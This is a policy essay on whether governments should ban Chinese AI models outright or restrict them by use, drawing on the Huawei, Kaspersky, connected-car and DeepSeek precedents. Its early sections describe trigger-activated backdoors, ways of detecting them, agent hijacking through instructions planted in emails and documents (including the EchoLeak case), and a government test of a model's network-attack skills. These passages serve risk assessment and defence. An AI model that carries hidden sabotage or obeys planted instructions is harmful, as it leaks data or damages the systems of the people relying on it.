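# Restricting Foreign AI Models According to How Each One Is Used

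## Why the same model carries different risks in different uses

Governments and companies outside China must decide how to handle Chinese AI models. Many of these models are free to download, cheap to run and good enough that foreign businesses already use them widely. An authority can ban a model everywhere because of its origin, or allow it for some uses and forbid it for others. The choice matters because the harm a model can do depends heavily on how it is used.

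In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its large language model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A ministry could download the model and use it for two jobs. In the archive, it would run on a machine with no network connection and summarize published reports for a clerk to read. In the computing department, the same files would run as an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The agent would change settings and install updates on live servers without anyone checking each step. If the model has a serious flaw, the archive gets a misleading summary of a document that anyone can look up, but the computing department could lose its servers.

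That loss is plausible. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders, and that it reached step 17 on average. This means that a model of this family has some of the skills needed to damage a network it can reach, though on the archive's machine it would have nothing to use them on. The testers had told K3 to attack and given it a way in, so the result is no evidence that it would attack anything unprompted.

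### Open weights, hosting and derived models

A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them to produce answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes weights as large tables of numbers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer usually doesn't publish the training data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, points out that users can run these models outside the developer's own app and adapt them to new purposes.

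Many users reach a model through a hosted service, using an app or a programming interface (API) to send requests to somebody else's servers. The host may not be the model's developer. In July 2026, seven providers were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at the same price as its developer, Moonshot (Willison 2026). Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it (Willison 2026). A customer's prompts go to whichever provider runs the model, and that provider may or may not be in China.

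Self-hosting means running a model on computers that the user controls or rents, so prompts need not reach the developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, this way. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's API (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The largest models need powerful hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Smaller offices will probably rent servers or choose a smaller model.

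That smaller model may well be a derived model, made by further training or compressing another developer's model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new derived models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese one. Derivation also makes a model's origin harder to determine. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate its R1 model, starting some from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Llama, which the American company Meta makes. A user who downloads a Llama-based version gets an American model that a Chinese company retrained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that open-weight models are often modified many times in several countries, which gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to identify who did.

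### What self-hosting removes and what it leaves

Someone who calls a Chinese model dangerous may mean that data reaches the developer, that the weights contain harmful behaviour, or that outsiders can exploit a weakness in the model. Self-hosting addresses the first risk but does little to reduce the other two.

Anyone who uses a developer's own app or API hands over their prompts and any documents in them, even if nothing malicious is hidden in the model. Meinhardt and colleagues note that this data may physically travel to China, where the government could gain access to it (Chinese laws can compel companies to cooperate). They judge that running the model locally, or with a trusted provider, greatly reduces this risk. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) states that a locally hosted model without a network connection cannot "phone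 home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. That protection depends partly on the missing connection. A self-hosted agent with open internet access no longer sends every prompt to the developer, but it could still send data out if something led it to.

Behaviour in the weights comes along with the download. Some of it is fairly visible. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on US policy, observes that a locally hosted Chinese model still repeats Communist Party positions, for instance on the Tiananmen Square massacre. The graver worry is sabotage, harmful behaviour that the maker or a later tamperer deliberately built in. Sabotage may stay dormant until a trigger appears, an input or circumstance that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Security researchers call such a mechanism a backdoor. As of December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues knew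 of no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. Self-hosting would not remove one, although a sabotaged model that can only produce text still needs a person, or another program, to act on that text. (Ordinary malware hidden in a model's files is a separate problem. It can run as soon as someone loads the model, but Microsoft treats it as a well-understood risk for which scanning tools already exist.)

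A model can also be free of sabotage but easy to fool. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. To test for this, CAISI plants such instructions in emails, calendar events and documents and records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. None of the publicly available attacks in the test succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but did less well than closed American ones. Chinese models therefore differ in how easily they can be hijacked, and American products can be hijacked too. Matsuoka describes EchoLeak, a case in which researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect internal data and pass it to an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

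Self-hosting can even make exploitation harder to manage. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it, but Casper and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably do any of this for copies already downloaded. Whoever runs the copy takes over these tasks. This is a light burden for the ministry's archive, where an attacker would have to plant text in a published report to get one bad summary, but a heavy one for the server agent, which may read error logs and outside messages all day.

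### Autonomy and access

The difference in risk between the archive and the servers comes mostly from two properties of the job, autonomy and access. Autonomy is how much a model may do before a person approves the result. Access is the data, systems and permissions available to the model in a given use. The two vary independently, though they are easy to confuse because the most alarming agents have a lot of both.

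Consider a read-only agent in a medical archive. It can open thousands of patients' files and change none of them, and staff request each lookup and read the answer. Its autonomy is low, yet its access is wide enough that a leak would be serious. A fully automatic spam filter is the reverse case. Nobody approves its decisions, but if its only permission is to move messages into a junk folder, the worst result is a missed email. (It does read the mail, so this holds only while the mail stays on the owner's machines.)

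Real use shows a similar spread. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sampled 998,481 actions that agents running on its models took with their tools. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, the harm that would follow if something went wrong. Risk is a different thing from access, though access drives much of it. These are average scores for some groups of similar actions:

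| What the agent does | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieves patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Installs fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Monitors email and flags urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Runs routine system health checks | 8.0 | 1.1 |

The examples exaggerate the contrast because they come from the extremes of the sample. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Only a few groups of actions scored high on both scales.

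Access is easier to enforce than autonomy. An operator can grant or withhold permission to read, change and send data separately, and software outside the model can enforce those limits. Matsuoka argues that even a perfectly backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network path that does not exist, or delete a file that it may only read. These limits work even if nobody knows what is in the model's weights. Autonomy is harder to limit because it depends on people's habits, which change. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they had not simply stopped watching. Still, by this measure the agent's autonomy had roughly doubled without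 anyone formally deciding to increase it.

### Why buyers fall back on origin

No present test can show that a model contains no hidden behaviour, so a buyer has reason to care who made a model even after testing it. A competent saboteur would train the model to act normally except when a chosen trigger appears, as researchers have done in experiments, so ordinary tests would see only the normal behaviour. The trigger could be a date, a language, a combination of topics or the presence of a particular tool, and nobody can try every combination. Inspecting the model's weights does not solve the problem, because there is no reliable way to predict from them what the model will do.

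Detection of sabotaged models is improving. Microsoft has a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of the data used to sabotage it, then checks those fragments for signs of a trigger. According to Matsuoka, it found 36 of 41 sabotaged models in one set of trials and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But the largest model in the trials had 14 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and Microsoft warns against treating it as a "silver bullet".

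In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still diverge. The method doesn't require a guess about the trigger, but it does need a clean model to start from and some prompts that come close to the trigger. In one test, they used a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models diverged. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 would mean that all the relevant groups came first and a random order would score about 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a single odd code word, the score was only 0.40. In one of their own sabotaged models, they also found only weak traces of the memorized training data that Microsoft's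 scanner relies on.

A clean scan makes sabotage less likely, but nobody can say by how much. Sellers offer little help. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, according to Just Security, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate any model that Microsoft does not sell directly. The maker's nationality is usually easy to find out. Matsuoka refuses to count it as any evidence of a backdoor, since anyone who later modifies or repackages a model could plant one, but he grants that the original developer has unusually broad power to do so because it controls the training. That power seems enough to make origin relevant where a hidden fault could do great damage, although origin is weak evidence about any particular model.

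### A blanket ban or a tiered rule

An origin restriction is a rule that limits a product because of the country or company it comes from. It is a blanket ban if it applies to every use within its scope, apart from individual waivers. A tiered rule is stricter for some uses of the product than for others.

The first argument for a blanket ban is that it is easy to apply. A purchasing officer has to know only who made the model, not what a dozen departments plan to do with it. No department can get round the rule by describing a risky use as harmless. A ban also covers uses that change later. Somebody might connect the archive's machine to the network so that it can fetch reports by itself, or, in an example from Just Security, code that a model wrote for a startup might end up with a defence contractor. If no test can rule out sabotage and a decent substitute is available, departments may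 lose little by giving up the model.

The ban catches models derived from a banned one only if someone traces their origin, and it does not stop attackers from hijacking an American agent. Just Security predicts that a rushed ban will fail because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This objection is strongest against an economy-wide ban, since a ministry has much more control over what runs on its own machines.

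Supporters of a tiered rule want to focus restrictions on uses where harm is possible. An archive could keep using a model to summarize documents, while a server agent would face tight permissions or a ban. Limiting a model's access also helps protect against people who hijack it or tamper with it later, whatever country it comes from. A tiered rule requires administrative work, because someone has to classify each use, confirm that the permissions match, and check again whenever the setup changes. A ministry that doesn't know which of its machines run Kimi, or what those machines connect to, is probably better off with a complete ban.

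Some proposals draw on both positions. A Just Security article recommends public testing first, then using the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict. It adds that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing.

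## Huawei, Kaspersky and connected cars: earlier limits set by function

Governments had to choose between blanket bans and tiered rules years before Chinese AI models became popular. In January 2020 Britain adopted a tiered rule that limited where in a network equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei could be used, then replaced most of it with a ban less than six months later. The US Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in June 2024, and in January 2025 it barred Chinese and Russian technology from certain functions in cars.

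### Britain keeps Huawei out of the network core

A mobile network has a core and an edge. The core checks customers' identities, routes their calls and data, and bills them. The edge, or access network, consists mainly of the masts and radio equipment that connect phones to the core. In 2020, as British operators were building fifth-generation (5G) networks, their three major suppliers of edge equipment were Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia.

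On 28 January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply some of the edge but none of the core. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published the details as advice to operators. The NCSC (2020) set limits for any high-risk vendor, its term for a supplier that poses an unusual threat to national security:

| Part of the network | What a high-risk vendor may supply |
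| --- | --- |
| Core functions, such as identity checks, subscriber records and internet gateways | Nothing |
| 5G masts and radio equipment | At most 35% of base station sites, carrying at most 35% of traffic |
| Edge equipment near certain national security sites | Nothing |
| Government networks and safety systems in critical infrastructure | Nothing |
| Voice systems, backups and systems that hold a lot of personal data | Depends on the operator's design |

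An operator could use only one high-risk vendor in any network, and only under a risk plan that the NCSC had designed and would oversee. Huawei was the only vendor with such a plan.

The NCSC labelled Huawei a high-risk vendor partly because of the company's Chinese origin. The agency worried that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to harm Britain, and that the Chinese state would continue cyber attacks on British interests. It also considered Huawei's engineering poor and its processes opaque. It told operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor would be Chinese.

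The agency was certain that some attacks on British networks would succeed, so it wanted to keep intruders away from the most important functions. It judged that nobody could manage the risk of using Huawei in the core. At the edge, it weighed that risk against the danger of relying on too few suppliers. If only Ericsson and Nokia were left, a fault in either company's equipment could knock out much of the country's mobile service. The cap kept Huawei in the market as a third supplier while preventing the country from depending on it.

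The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) records the agency's evidence that 35% was a judgement and not a scientific calculation. Two witnesses thought the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share, so practicality may have influenced it. The agency also told the committee it could not justify excluding Huawei completely on cyber security grounds alone.

Operators and officials could check whether a network complied, because base stations are physical objects at known addresses, operators can measure their traffic, and only a few companies run national networks. The NCSC also directed a Huawei-owned evaluation centre in Banbury, where specialists examined the company's products. The advice was not yet legally binding, although the government planned to legislate. BT told the committee that it would spend £500 million to get Huawei's share of its edge equipment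 down to the cap.

### Australia's objection

Australia had already rejected this kind of line. In August 2018 the ministers Morrison and Fifield accepted that earlier networks had a clear boundary between core and edge, but predicted that 5G would gradually erase it (*Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, 2018). Self-driving cars and remote surgery need very fast responses, and operators can save time by placing some of the computing next to the base stations instead of sending the data to a distant core. This moves sensitive functions out of the well-protected core, and an attacker who controls edge equipment may be able to get around the core's defences.

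The ministers said the government had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. They warned carriers that using vendors likely to take foreign government orders that conflict with Australian law could leave a 5G network inadequately protected. Their statement did not mention Huawei or China.

Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, explained the advice behind this decision two months later in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (Burgess, 2018). He recalled that Australia used to confine high-risk vendors to the edge of its networks, as Britain later would. His staff had worked with operators and vendors to find a way to protect 5G networks that contained such equipment. After that work, he advised the government to exclude those vendors entirely, because he thought a threat anywhere in a 5G network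 would endanger all of it.

British experts disagreed with Australia. The NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, argued that 5G spreads sensitive functions more widely but that operators can still group them and keep them apart from the rest. *5G Cyber Security*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, also found that core and edge functions remain technically distinct. The US cyber security agency CISA sided with Australia. Its draft paper *Edge vs. Core* (2020) advises operators to avoid untrusted equipment in both the core and the edge, and rejects the distinction as a basis for managing risk. But it acknowledges that a problem at the edge may not reach the core, and that operators can limit the damage by isolating parts of their networks.

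Some of this disagreement was about timing. iTWire's *CommsWire* (2018) reported that Australia's agency later said Burgess had been referring to "mature" 5G networks, and that technical specialists still disputed the claim. The government had not changed its position by 2025, and the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G security guidance* (2025) still described the distinction as disappearing over time. So nearly seven years after the ministers' statement, even Australia's government did not treat the change as complete. A line that was workable in 2020 could still have needed redrawing later.

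The British rule partly addressed the Australian objection. The NCSC listed the forbidden core functions by name, more than twenty of them for 5G alone, and included any that future technical standards might define. If an operator moved one of those functions to a base station site, Huawei still could not supply it. But Huawei's radio equipment might then sit beside the function, and the operator would have to keep the two apart.

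AI models pose a similar but more acute problem because their functions can change without new equipment, as when someone connects the archive's machine to the network. A rule that names forbidden functions would cover this change if someone noticed it.

### Why Britain reversed itself

On 14 July 2020 the British government announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year. They would also have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Ministers put the total cost of the restrictions at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years.

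The government blamed American sanctions. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department had restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips, including chips that other companies made for it abroad. An NCSC analysis from July explains why this affected British security. Huawei could rebuild its products around generic chips from other companies, but the NCSC doubted that Huawei could do this safely, given the company's record in software engineering. Alternatively, Huawei and its partners could try to recreate the tools for designing and making chips without American technology, which would normally take decades.

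If that second effort succeeded, British networks would receive equipment made in a hurry with tools that no outsider had examined. The NCSC expected it to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in such equipment. The sanctions also threatened the evaluation centre. It was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it new products or designs.

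The agency therefore stopped approving new 5G equipment that the sanctions affected, but it continued to accept older Huawei equipment. It also allowed new Huawei equipment in fibre broadband during a transition period, because Nokia was the only established alternative there and relying on a single supplier seemed more dangerous. It had considered removing all Huawei equipment from the country's networks, but concluded that replacing so much in a short time would create far more risk than leaving it in place.

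The order to remove Huawei from 5G went further than this analysis, although the 2027 deadline avoided the rush that the agency feared. Politics may explain the difference. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) said that Britain had given in to pressure from the United States and many members of the governing Conservative Party. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* acknowledged the hostile political climate but argued that the security advice had changed because Huawei might no longer be able to function as a supplier. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that both geopolitics and technical considerations had shaped the policy.

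On either account, the reversal did not show that the distinction between core and edge was wrong. RUSI found no change in Britain's assessment of China's intentions or in its principles for managing risk, and the ban on Huawei in the core stayed in force. Britain had allowed Huawei at the edge on the understanding that the NCSC could examine its equipment, and the sanctions undermined that condition. The July decision did not settle Australia's separate objection.

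A tiered rule for AI models could also lose its basis if officials could no longer test new releases. Downloaded weights are easier to manage in one respect, because a copy an agency has tested does not change when its maker loses access to chips, though the next version would still need full testing.

### The Kaspersky ban

The US government has a broad power to restrict foreign information technology, which an executive order of 2019 created and Commerce Department regulations put into effect. It applies to products and services from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The list of adversaries includes China and Russia. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains, the department can forbid people to acquire, import, install, deal in or use such technology if it finds at least one of these dangers:

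- an undue risk of sabotage to information technology in the United States
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy
- an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans

Commerce first used this power in June 2024, against Kaspersky. The company had more than 400 million users worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024).

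The *Final Determination* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security covers Kaspersky's cybersecurity and antivirus software. Antivirus software needs unusually deep access to a computer because it has to open almost any file, block or delete programs that look dangerous, and accept frequent updates from its maker. According to Just Security's summary of the finding, this access created an unacceptable risk, however well the software performed, because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist* reports that a senior Commerce official said the Russian government had shown the ability and intent to use companies like Kaspersky to collect Americans' data and compromise their systems.

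Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted third party verify the security of its products, but Commerce decided that only a complete prohibition would be enough. Inspection would have done little about the danger Commerce described, because the maker of a program can send out a harmful update after the inspection or withhold one that customers need. Britain had relied on inspection for Huawei's edge equipment but had never accepted it for the core, and antivirus software is the equivalent of core equipment on a customer's computer.

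The ban also covered products sold under other companies' names, because Commerce counted Kaspersky software built into third parties' hardware or programs as part of the risk, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024). The department exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, security training and similar services that only provide information. Commerce had singled out one company because of its origin, but it still distinguished between products that run with deep access to a customer's computer and advice that a person reads.

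Commerce made the ban practical by acting against the seller, so nobody had to search private computers. Kaspersky had to stop selling the software in the United States and, after a transition period, stop updating copies already in use. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024) quotes the department's assurance that people who continued to use the software would face no legal penalty but would do so at their own risk. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value if it cannot recognize new threats, so most customers had a good reason to switch.

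A ban on an AI developer would not have the same effect, because downloaded models keep working without updates. The Kaspersky reasoning therefore fits a Chinese developer's hosted service, which the developer can change at any time, better than a self-hosted model. It also fits an agent with administrator permissions better than a program that only summarizes text. In every case, the developer could still build in sabotage before release.

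### Connected cars

The connected vehicle rule of January 2025 applies to a category of technology rather than a named company. The category consists of two functions that could let an outsider collect data from a car or interfere with its driving. Commerce banned this technology wherever a company subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it, according to Just Security.

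The Commerce Department's connected-car rule applies to two functions. The first is communication with the outside world, for which the rule covers hardware and software that let a car send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, including mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The second is automated driving, for which it covers only software. To give manufacturers time to change suppliers, Commerce set the software restrictions to begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030.

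The exclusions follow the same reasoning. A Chinese company may still supply the cameras, radar and laser sensors that a car uses to detect its surroundings, and equipment that only receives signals, such as satellite navigation and ordinary radio. Seats, windows and most other parts fall outside the rule because they serve neither function. Commerce also left out vehicles over 10,000 pounds and firmware, the low-level software that controls a piece of hardware.

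Open-source software is also exempt, unless a company has modified it for its own products without sharing the result. Open-weight models would not fit this exemption easily, because it depends on people being able to read and study the complete source code, which a model's weights do not allow.

A company has a Chinese or Russian link under the rule if it is incorporated in either country or has its headquarters or main place of business there. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese or Russian owners control it, and a large minority stake can be enough. A car maker under Chinese control therefore may not sell cars with the restricted systems in the United States, even if it builds them in Mexico or in the United States itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), the procedural rule for the whole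 programme, is similarly broad, covering technology that such companies design, develop, manufacture or supply.

Enforcement relies on the fairly small number of companies that make or import cars and their communication hardware. These companies must declare to Commerce that their products comply, so they have to find out who made the relevant parts and wrote the software. That is a lot of work for a product with thousands of parts, but manufacturers already keep records of their suppliers. The government can penalize false declarations. Companies can apply for permission to make sales that the rule would otherwise forbid.

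Of these three precedents, the car rule is the closest to a function-based limit on AI models. Commerce could, for example, forbid Chinese models in agents that administer critical systems but allow them in text summarizers. However, a car's radio module does the same job for the life of the car, while any customer can connect a summarizer to new tools. A declaration from the model's supplier would be weak evidence of how the customer later used it, so the organization that runs the model would have to make the declaration and keep it up to date.

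### The proposal to apply these powers to AI models

In August 2026 Daniel Remler, who previously led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, argued in Just Security that both American precedents could be applied to Chinese AI models. The Commerce Department could use its power over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting these models or sending requests to Chinese developers' servers. His main targets are cloud providers, coding platforms and sellers of business software, which are much easier to supervise than individuals who download weights.

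If Commerce followed the Kaspersky precedent, it would designate particular developers, such as Moonshot, based on their ties to Chinese security services. Remler compares this to how the department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Designation would be fairly simple to apply to a hosting company, because each model it offers has a known developer. It would be harder to apply to derived models. The third-party clause in the Kaspersky decision suggests that Commerce could pursue them, but it would have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese model someone else's product.

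The alternative is a category rule like the one for cars, with limits based on the public tests that Remler recommends. He thinks the test results would persuade allies and help the rule survive a court challenge. Relying on tests would also make the rule quite different from the car rule and the Kaspersky ban. In both, the Commerce Department treated foreign control itself as the danger, so it banned Kaspersky regardless of how well its software performed, and no test can make a Chinese-made car radio legal.

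That difference exposes a tension in the proposal. If Commerce fears that Beijing could order a developer to sabotage a future release, clean tests of the current release are only partly reassuring, and the department might restrict the model anyway. If it fears mainly that outsiders could hijack a weak model, testing is the right basis for restrictions, but the same standard should apply to American models. Remler does want one set of standards for all models. Restricting by use also requires a stable boundary between uses, and he warns that ordinary and critical uses tend to merge.

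The testing Remler proposes would need money and faster decisions. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. He recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. By contrast, the American and British governments published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. Any resulting standards would be voluntary at first. Remler expects cloud providers and large customers to adopt them before the government writes them into its contracts, as happened with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive government information at defence contractors.

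It is unclear whether the Commerce office that runs the programme will have much of a role by then. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose a national security risk, and has recently issued a series of rules that use the list to restrict technology linked to foreign adversaries. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Peter Jeydel, a lawyer at the firm Troutman, argues that these rules raise serious questions about the Commerce office's purpose and future. The office has broader legal power, which covers software and services well beyond telecoms, but the FCC is currently the more active regulator.

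## The US federal bans on DeepSeek

Remler's proposal would limit what American companies can do with Chinese models. The federal government had already begun to restrict its own use of them, starting with DeepSeek's. Congress barred DeepSeek's models from the Defence Department in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that removes them from civilian agencies. Both rules treat a disconnected summarizer the same as an agent that runs servers. But they cover far fewer developers than Remler's proposal, since neither automatically applies to Moonshot's Kimi or the models of most other Chinese developers.

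### The Defence Department's rule

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, bans DeepSeek at the Defence Department. The text, archived by AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the defence secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI, including successor models, from DeepSeek, from High Flyer (the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek), or from a company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. DeepSeek therefore could not escape the ban by moving its work to a sister company.

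A second, much larger category is the "covered artificial intelligence company". A company that produces or provides AI models or applications belongs to it if at least one of these is true:

- It has its legal home in a "covered nation", which another statute defines as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The defence secretary finds that one of those countries owns, controls or influences it, and that nothing adequately limits that influence.
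- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American trade blacklists, or on the Defence Department's list of "Chinese military companies". The department issued a new version of the military list in June 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Moonshot would presumably meet the first condition because it is a Chinese company. But the secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance against companies in this category, and the guidance would cover only AI that he determines is a risk to national security. So under Section 1532 the department may use Moonshot's Kimi unless the secretary acts, whereas it may not use a DeepSeek model unless he waives the ban.

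Contractors may not use covered AI in performing a contract with the department. If the secretary issues guidance against other companies, the prohibition also covers their AI. The wording does not restrict the rest of a contractor's business, so an engineering firm could apparently use a DeepSeek model to write advertisements for its civilian products but not to design a missile part. The rule thus separates uses by who is paying for the work, not by what could go wrong. This boundary may also be hard to maintain. If the firm's programmers write a software library with DeepSeek's help for a commercial customer, and colleagues later reuse it in a defence project, it is unclear whether the firm has used DeepSeek on the contract. The section does not mention subcontractors.

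The secretary can waive the ban case by case if a waiver is necessary for any of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis that national security needs
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other military operations
- "mission critical functions"

He must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk.

The same act has a separate rule for the intelligence agencies, described in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The rule gave the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, 60 days to write standards that require them to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems, which are roughly those that handle classified, military or intelligence work. The standards also apply to contractors that run such systems for the agencies, and must include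 exceptions for research and national security purposes.

Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, but Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". An intelligence agency that downloads the weights and runs them with its own software is arguably not using the DeepSeek application. Congress may not have intended this gap, and the Director could close it in the standards.

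### The supply chain law behind the civilian order

DHS based its order on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces that law to an earlier action against Kaspersky. In 2017, DHS told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Congress then set up a permanent procedure for such cases. The Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software to Americans in 2024.

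The law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body of officials from several agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes how it works. People inside or outside the government can refer a supplier or product to the council, which reviews public and non-public information. It can then recommend exclusion, which bars agencies from buying the product, or removal, which requires them to replace what they already have. The homeland security secretary makes the final decision for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Suppliers have only limited recourse after that.

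The law applies to suppliers from any country. The first order under it took effect in July 2025 and indefinitely excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The order against DeepSeek is an origin restriction because of the reasons DHS gave for it rather than the law itself.

### Order 2026-01

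The DeepSeek decision is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Its listed release date is 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 20 October. The start of the ban is slightly uncertain. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) mentions a report that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin directed the exclusion in a 26 June letter, and notes that the public order does not explain the discrepancy.

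Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. Civilian agencies may no longer buy from DeepSeek or its affiliates, and must keep these companies' products off their lists of approved products and out of the online marketplaces where officials shop. They must also remove any of these products they already have, along with other companies' products developed "using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies must do all this immediately unless they seek an exception.

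The order exempts national security systems and systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence, even though a hidden fault would do the most damage there. This is probably because the 2018 law puts such systems under the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, which left DHS with no power over them. The three rules apply to Defence Department systems, intelligence agencies' systems and those covered by the order, so they may miss classified systems at civilian departments outside the intelligence community. Ordinary security rules for classified computers probably keep DeepSeek off those systems anyway.

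An agency that wanted an exception had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to its mission-critical functions or considerations of national interest. It also had to list any other measures it would take against the risk. CISA, which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request in writing. The deadline, counted from 24 July, was 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. EconoTimes found nothing in the public documents about whether any agency had applied.

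Until an agency has removed everything, DHS encourages it to monitor traffic in and out of its network, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity. These measures limit what a model can reach and send, and an agency could use them permanently to make a DeepSeek model safer. DHS recommends them only for the transition, although an agency could presumably have proposed them when requesting an exception.

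The order also affects contractors. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a standard contract clause that forbids contractors to supply or use any product covered by an applicable order when performing a contract. Contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for such orders. After the Acronis order, a commentator in the National Law Review complained that contractors could only guess what counts as prohibited "use". The same doubt applies to DeepSeek and probably matters more there, because an employee can use a language model for five minutes and leave no trace in the finished work.

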